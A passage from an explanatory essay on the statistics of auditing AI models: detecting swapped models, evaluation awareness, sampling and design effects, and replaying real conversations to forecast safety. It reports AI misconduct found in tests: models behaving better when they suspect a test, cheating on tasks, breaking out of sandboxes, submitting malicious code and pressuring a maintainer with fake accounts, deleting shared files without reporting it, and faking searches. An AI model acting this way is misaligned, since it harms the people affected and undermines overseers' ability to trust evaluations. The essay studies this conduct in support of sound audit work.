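3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If the models differ, answers from different sets should be less alike.
4. Shuffle the answers to each prompt into two random sets, thousands of times, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
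5. Conclude that the models differ if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The number of answers needed to detect a swap depends on how much the substitute differs from the audited model. Suppose the auditor compares only refusals, and the audited model refuses 10% of a set of borderline requests. If the substitute refuses 20%, the auditor needs about 200 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the swap. If it refuses 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 from each. Comparing whole answers uses more information than counting refusals, so the auditor can often use fewer answers.

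*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied a test of this kind to three services that resell access to well-known models. It tested eight model configurations on four sets of questions, for a total of 32 comparisons. At one service, answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on both mathematics and science questions. At the 5% level, one or two of the 32 comparisons would be expected to fail by chance even if every model were genuine, but a separate method of identifying models broadly agreed with the results.

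A service can pass simply because the auditor collected too little data, as can happen in Cen and Shah's audit of feeds. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore cautions against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. The result also applies only to the prompts tested.

A failed test means the earlier conclusion may no longer apply. It doesn't show bad faith, since the company may have announced an update or changed only the instructions around the model.

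### Models that notice the test

Unlike invoices in an audit, frontier models increasingly recognise, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

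Other measurements give very different figures, partly because they count different things:

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice | 43% |
| Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model | Correctly identified a test | 80% |
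| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 2.3% |

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the Opus figures, which come from AISI's testing. The previous model identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). An auditor who only searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have concluded that awareness was falling.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own investigation, which produced the 43% figure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly those states connected awareness to a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%.

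Evaluation awareness occurs in models from more than one company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within months.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless would not be a problem for an auditor. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude, where it allows the model to mention that it suspects a test but encourages it to act as if the consequences may be real. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests but hardly estimates how much this awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

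An auditor can test directly whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested by changing that belief and keeping everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment, using a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the prompt told the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but has stronger safeguards against misuse.

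peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task. A sentence in the prompt may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion. But the result fits earlier evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test, and fell when they added it.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted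 malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. This is a weak reason to dismiss the results as an artefact of testing, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

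### How a 5% rate reads as 0.2%

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the test items and always behaves well on those. If its deviation rate is p on the other items, and also in real use, the auditor will on average measure

measured rate = (1 − a) × p

With p at 5% and *a* at 0.96, this gives 0.2%. The table shows the effect for other values of *a*, and how often a sample of 59 would contain no deviations.

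| Share of test items recognised | Measured rate when the true rate is 5% | Chance that 59 items are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 1% | 55% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 89% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 97% |

A larger sample does not help, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure, 0.2%.

If the auditor knew *a*, they could correct for it by dividing the upper limit by 1 − *a*. With *a* at 0.96, about 60 of the 1,497 clean items would have gone unrecognised, and the corrected upper limit would be 5%. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in *a*. If the model actually recognised 99% of the items, the limit should be 20%. Nobody knows *a* precisely, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

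It would also be wrong to put AISI's 96% into the formula and conclude that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves 25 times as often as tests suggest. Considering that a situation might be a test is weaker than recognising one, and a model that recognises a test may still misbehave. If the deviation rate on recognised items is q instead of zero, the measured rate becomes (1 − a) × p + a × q. Here is what that gives for peralice's two models if each recognised 96% of test items, and if recognition had the same effect as the extra line in the prompt:

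| Model | Cheating without the line (p) | Cheating with the line (q) | Rate an auditor would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 8% |

The auditor's estimate would be nearly right for Fable 5.1 but wrong by a factor of four for Fable 5.2, although both models recognise the same share of tests.

The formula also assumes that the model never suspects a test in real use. If it wrongly suspects a test half the time, and behaves well then too, its deviation rate in real use is 2.5% instead of 5%. If it suspected a test equally often in audits and in real use, the audit would measure its true rate. The bias depends on how well the model can tell tests from real work, so testers who report a figure like 96% should also report how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

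#### Better training or better recognition?

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

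If Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios, and behave perfectly in all of them, to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% makes that conceivable. But if awareness shaped its behaviour in only 43% of the scenarios, as in Anthropic's transcripts, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%. Training therefore probably explains much of the improvement, though these figures come from different tests and can't prove it. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness made models newer than Mythos 5 behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

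### Tests that are harder to recognise

If models can tell invented tasks from real ones, testers could give the new model real requests from last month's users, with permission and without names. If this cut the share of items the model recognises as tests from 96% to 50%, testers would measure a true rate of 5% as 2.5% instead of 0.2%.

This works best when the model only has to write one answer. An agent takes many steps, and once it does something the original agent did not, the record of the real task no longer shows what should happen next. The testers then have to simulate the files, websites and replies. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistencies in a simulation can give the test away. Connecting the agent to real systems would avoid this, but the AISI incident shows what can go wrong. Ordinary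 requests also rarely contain the dangerous situations testers most want to examine.

Testers can instead sample what the model does in real use and judge it afterwards, much as a platform samples views. The model then has no test to recognise, so the measured rate needs no correction for *a*. OpenAI, for example, monitors models while its own staff use them. However, any harm in the sample has already happened, which is tolerable for a rude answer but not for a cyberattack.

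An auditor who can't prevent a model from recognising the audit can at least measure the effect of recognition by repeating peralice's experiment, adding the extra line to a random half of the items. About 35 runs in each half would usually be enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7%, but detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 in each half. If the model already suspects a test in nearly every run, the line will change little, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test.

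To get around that, testers need to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested, which requires access to its internals. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have such access, partly to alter a model's internal state during a test and see whether it behaves worse. It argues that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. But altering a model's internal state can affect more than its suspicion, so testers should also try unrelated alterations of the same strength. If those make the model behave just as badly, its suspicion probably wasn't what kept the measured rate low.

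## Auditing a model whose inputs cannot be listed

Even if a model does not detect that it is being tested, the results can be misleading, because the test items may differ from the tasks people later give it. An auditor of invoices guards against this by drawing the sample from the ledger, but there is no equivalent list of a frontier model's inputs to sample from.

### Why there is no sampling frame

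The main obstacle to auditing a model whose inputs cannot be listed is that nobody can draw from those inputs at random with the right probabilities. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and before release nobody knows how often users will type the rest. The number of possible inputs is a smaller obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different inputs of twenty tokens, but the size of a population barely affects how large a sample an auditor needs.

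Long conversations make this harder because a user's tenth message depends on the model's first nine answers, so the messages people sent to an old model differ somewhat from those they would send to a new one. When a model works as an agent, its input also includes the web pages, files and error messages that its actions bring up. People also invent new uses after release, often because the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

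Nobody could list every feed a recommender system might produce either, but a platform knows its users and posts, and its logs can later provide a list of the feeds it did produce. An AI developer's logs help much less in deciding whether to release a new model, because nobody has used it yet. If the developer lets anyone download the model, nobody will ever have a complete log of its use.

Testers therefore have to consider both the audit distribution, which is the mix of inputs they test the model on, and the deployment distribution, which is the mix it receives in real use. A test can misrepresent how the model behaves in real use because it used too few inputs or because the two distributions differ.

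### How much information a test set contains

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 test questions correctly. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out, people report such a number because they expect it to generalise, not because they care about those 500 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this expectation explicit by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error of the score s is then

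√(s × (1 − s) / n)

which is 1.6 percentage points here. The score is 86%, and the 95% interval runs from 83% to 89%.

This interval is about similar questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on similar questions beyond it, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work.

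The simple formula also requires independent questions, but test writers often produce them in groups. A reading test may include several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the later questions add little information. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which grows when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On one popular reading test, it was three times as large as the simple standard error, which means the questions provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would.

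Repeated runs of one scenario form a group too. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the loss of information is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With 25 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 2,500 runs are as informative as about 81 independent runs.

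| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 57 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 81 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 83 |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 676 |

With 25 scenarios, the total cannot exceed 25/0.3, or about 83, however many runs the tester does. Writing 225 more scenarios would help far more than doing another 22,500 runs, but it is much harder work.

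A correlation of 0.3 is, if anything, low. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured values from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model, on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents. At 0.774, the 2,500 runs would be equivalent to only 32 independent runs. A high correlation is good for a customer, who wants an agent to do the same thing every time, but it means that a tester learns little from repeating a task.

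None of this matters to someone who only wants to know how a model behaves in those 25 scenarios, because every run is evidence of that behavior.

Even different scenarios may not be independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found signs that the test items depended on one another. The scaffold, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, can also affect results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) combined 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. It separates a model's average performance from how well the model suits a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark. Because that fit alone can change the ranking, a test that runs 1,000 tasks on one scaffold may not show how models would rank on another.

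### Twenty-five opportunities to cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

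Since a model can't cheat in more than 100% of its runs of a scenario, each average implies a minimum number of scenarios in which it cheated at least once:

| Model | Average cheating rate | Scenarios with some cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | at least 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | at least 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | at least 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | at least 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | at least 16 |

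The table is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these 25 scenarios. The difference probably extends to other tasks that offer a shortcut, because Flash cheated in many different situations.

Small differences are much less likely to carry over to other scenarios. Cheating in every run of one scenario would add 4 points to a model's average, so one scenario could account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. A different set of 25 scenarios might have reversed their order. Astra's 0.8% could also mean that it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others. In that case, a customer whose work resembles that scenario should expect a rate nearer 20%.

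Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Faisal doesn't mention whether the interval accounts for the choice of scenarios or only for randomness between runs. Comparisons between models can be more precise than such intervals suggest, because all the models face the same scenarios. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and then averaging the differences. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

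The 25 scenarios aren't a random sample, though, and no interval can correct for that. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, and there was no list of all possible tasks to draw from. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for customers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

The rates also don't measure the share of everyday tasks on which agents cheat, since everyday tasks may offer a tempting shortcut less often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 incidents from real use that users reported in public posts, but these can't provide that share either without a count of the tasks that went well. The reports are more useful as ideas for new scenarios.

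AISI uses an automated monitor to measure cheating in its own evaluations. It presents the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Its definition of cheating covers going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

### From the test to real use

In comments on a NIST draft, Princeton SAGE cites a growing number of field reports that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. A tester can bound this gap by making two assumptions about how the audit and deployment distributions differ.

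Divide all inputs into kinds, such as coding tasks and health questions. For each kind k, let a_k be its share of the test, b_k its share of real use, and f_k the model's failure rate on it. The failure rate in the test is the sum of a_k × f_k, and the rate in real use is the sum of b_k × f_k. Now assume that:

- no tested kind is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, so b_k is at most w × a_k
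- the kinds missing from the test make up a share q of real use

The tested kinds then add at most w times the tested rate to the real rate. The missing kinds add at most q, which would happen if the model failed on every one of them. Therefore:

real failure rate ≤ w × tested failure rate + q

Here is an invented test of 3,000 runs that concentrates on hostile requests, as safety tests often do:

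| Kind of input | Share of the test | Share of real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests for dangerous help | 70% | 0.5% | 0.007 |
| Coding | 29% | 47.5% | 1.6 |
| Personal advice | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Anything else | 0% | 2% | not tested |

The largest ratio is 50, so w = 50 and q = 2%. If none of the 3,000 runs is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the tested rate. The limit for real use is

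50 × 0.1% + 2% = 7%

which is seventy times as high. The reason is easy to see in the table, since only 30 of the 3,000 runs tested the kind of input that makes up half of real use.

Spreading the same 3,000 runs over the tested kinds in proportion to real use would lower w to about 1 and the limit to 2.1%. Nearly all of that 2.1% is q, which more testing of the same kinds cannot reduce. The missing invoices had the same effect on the ledger audit.

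The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs were 25 scenarios repeated 120 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, they would provide about as much information as 82 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate in the test would then be 3.6%, and multiplying it by 50 gives 180%, which is useless as a limit because no rate can exceed 100%. The failure rate on each kind of input also has to be the same in the test as in real use, which might not be true if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

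The limit describes the worst case, where all the failures fall on the kinds most underrepresented in the test. A tester with enough runs of each kind can do better by weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of real use, as YouTube does with its strata. But this also requires knowing the shares, and it leaves q unchanged.

### Estimating the share nobody has tested

It may seem impossible to measure how much of real use consists of things nobody has thought of. There is a surprisingly simple estimate, though, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take a random sample of conversations, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once:

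unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen once / number of conversations

If 400 of 10,000 sampled conversations are each the only one of its kind in the sample, about 4% of traffic belongs to kinds that the sample doesn't contain.

The reason is that a conversation removed at random from the 10,000 has a 4% chance of being one of the 400 whose kind doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next conversation is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 4%. If 150 other kinds appeared exactly twice, the margin of error is about half a percentage point either way.

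A test that includes every kind in the sample would therefore have a q of about 4%, which raises the example's limit from 7% to 9%. Skipping the 400 kinds seen only once would raise q further, to about 7%, because the same method estimates that those kinds make up 2 × 150 / 10,000, or 3%, of traffic.

The estimate applies only to the traffic from which the sample came. If a new model can run an online shop and the old one couldn't, a sample of the old model's conversations will include almost none with shopkeepers, and the count of kinds seen once can't be used to predict their arrival. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold, because a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The values of w and q would be natural assumptions to state. A developer could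 recalculate them every week and withdraw the conclusion if either became too large.

The auditor also decides what counts as a kind, so an auditor who wants a low estimate of the unseen share can choose broad kinds. If the kinds are as broad as "coding" and "advice", every kind will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. The estimate will be close to 100% if the kinds are as narrow as "debugging a Python script that sorts Hungarian invoices", because nearly every conversation will be unique.

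The transfer bound only works if the model's failure rate within each kind is the same in the test as in real use, which gives some guidance on how narrowly to define each kind. "Coding" is too broad if the model behaves well on small scripts and badly on large projects, and the test contains only scripts. An auditor can't define the kinds exactly right, but can report the unseen share at several levels of detail. If that share is 1% at one level and 30% at the next, readers should be wary of a conclusion that depends on the 1%.

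### Replaying real conversations

Laboratories have a more direct way of matching the test to real use, which is to take it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw random user messages from an earlier model's recent conversations, and keep everything up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
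3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies, and use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the conversations that OpenAI can sample, this approach brings w close to 1 without anyone having to define kinds of input. The replayed conversations also look much less like tests to a model than ordinary evaluations do.

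The forecasts were informative but far from exact. The researchers compared replay, which uses a uniform sample of ordinary traffic, with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them. When the real rate of a type of prohibited content, such as hate speech, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7.

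Replay did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defence, since a forecast is most valuable when something changes, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much.

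The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A larger sample wouldn't have helped. The main cause was apparently that the replay software differed from the live service, and without such differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The transfer bound would also have been wrong, because the model failed at different rates on the same inputs in the test and in real use.

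#### Misbehaviour nobody was looking for

Williams and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on how common any new type of misbehaviour could be after release, similar to the estimate of unseen inputs. They sampled about 700,000 replies by GPT-5.4 and found no new type. A type that occurred in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they could therefore conclude with 95% confidence that none occurred that often.

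The conclusion depends on the automated search finding every type that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but that is only one type, and a fairly common one.

#### What privacy leaves out

The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the programming interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. These exclusions protect customers, and the file exclusion was a technical limitation. But people may well use temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm. For OpenAI's models as a whole, everything left out belongs in q, which could be large.

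Old logs also reflect what people thought worth asking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that replaying a queue of work leaves out anything that somebody rejected before it entered the queue. Similarly, users who learned that the old model couldn't do their accounts will have stopped asking it to. Use also changes while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though updates to the instructions around the model may explain part of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

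#### Replaying work with tools

Testers have to simulate at least some of an agent's tools to replay its work safely. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a common compromise for customer-service agents: the agent can read real help pages, but tools that would change something return invented responses. This setup let testers run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls, but it couldn't show what the agent's actions would have done to the company's real systems.

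OpenAI went further, basing simulations on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still be able to tell the sessions apart.

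#### What outsiders can sample

Outside evaluators mostly lack recent logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations on each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more. This is accurate enough for an outsider to spot large differences, but hardly enough to certify a rate. The method might also work less well for other companies' models, because WildChat users were talking to OpenAI's.

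Some evaluators get private records, but then the company controls the sampling frame. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry METR carried out on OpenAI's premises. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI provided a more complete set after METR pointed out gaps. An evaluator who doesn't notice gaps has no reason to ask for more records. Finding missing transcripts, like finding a company's unrecorded debts, requires a separate source. That source could be billing records, which count the tokens each customer used. If the transcripts contain far fewer tokens than the company billed, some of the population is missing from the frame.

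## Failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer with a complete log of real conversations could sample it and still find no example of the failures that matter most. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one answer in a million takes a sample of about 3 million answers with no failures. Even if OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 replies contained no failures, the upper limit on the rate would be about 4 in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day would still fail about 1,000 times daily, which may be tolerable for rude replies but not for usable instructions for making a biological weapon.

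### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

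They also calculated how far someone with no other evidence can rely on a clean test record. If a system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s), so it has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, a model that has given a million clean answers has only about a 0.1% chance of giving a billion more without a failure.

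Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Testing can be practical for a system that rarely has to act, if engineers can test it much faster than real time.

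Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three billion test answers are enough to support a limit of one in a billion, and a service that gives a billion answers a day produces that many in three days. Judging the answers is harder, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms and would also miss some real failures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by Littlewood and Strigini, describes a similar shift in conventional software, where cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and the judging of results had become more important. It also rejects a single numerical limit for all systems, because the evidence available differs so much.

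The problem is harder to avoid with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If they did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so testing for those would take only a few million miles.

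### The operational profile

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Software engineers describe real use, or the deployment distribution, with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand on a system and how often each occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a method for constructing one, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

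A model has a different failure rate for each usage profile. If a model fails on one tax question in 10,000 and one coding task in 10 million, a tax adviser who uses it for tax 90% of the time and coding otherwise will see a failure about once in 11,000 uses. A programmer who asks about tax once in 1,000 uses will see one about once in 5 million, and half of those failures will concern tax. The central claim of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) is that reliability depends on the user in this way.

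When failures are rare, small errors in the profile matter a lot. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the profile from a usage log but allows for uncertainty about it. The method it uses gives each kind of demand a range instead of a single share. If m of the M logged demands are of one kind, its share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight the assessor gives to prior opinion, measured in imaginary demands. If the programmer's log contains 1,000 uses and none about tax, and s is 2, the share of tax questions could be anything from 0% to 0.2%. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 1 to 3 in 10 million.

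The programmer's example assumes that the assessor has thought of tax questions and knows how often the model fails on them. Kinds of input that nobody has tested are harder to account for. Under the transfer bound, an assessor can claim a failure rate below one in a million only if these inputs make up less than one in a million of real uses. A log of 10,000 conversations can't establish that.

### Starting from prior confidence

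Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce the number of trials needed by also using what the assessor knew before testing. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only two statements from the assessor: how confident they are that the system meets its engineering goal, and the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit both statements.

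For a clean record, this worst case is simple. It puts all the favourable belief exactly at the goal, ε, and all the unfavourable belief just above the claimed limit, p, where testing is least able to expose it. If θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, then after n clean trials

confidence that the rate is below p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a developer aims for one failure in 100 million answers and wants to claim fewer than one in a million, with 95% confidence.

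| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

The savings come from the assessor's prior confidence, as the last row shows. An assessor who is already 95% sure doesn't need to test, and one who is 90% sure needs only enough evidence to reach 95%. For self-driving cars with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles of driving, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one with 10% confidence needs 476 million. No amount of failure-free driving could support a claim stricter than the goal, because nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs supports one.

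With 90% prior confidence, the cars need to drive about 190 million miles without a death to support a claim of fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. If one person dies, they need to drive 3.9 billion miles to support the same claim.

Changing the system also requires more testing, which is a problem for AI developers because they release new models every few months. After the first version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, an assessor who is 99% sure that a new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles to make the same claim about it. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first version needed.

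The method also depends on good records and independent trials. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. It finds that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI log that mixes needless refusals with dangerous answers could be similarly misleading. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor starts with too little confidence and the tests may be correlated, good results can eventually lower confidence, presumably because a very long run without failures could also mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

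It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a frontier model meets a goal of one in 100 million. Engineers can gain such confidence in a simple shutdown system by verifying its design, but nobody can yet verify a large language model this way. A developer could instead point to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development process has succeeded all n times, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successful models would give 90%. But the developer would have to show that all eight met the goal and that the ninth is similar in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

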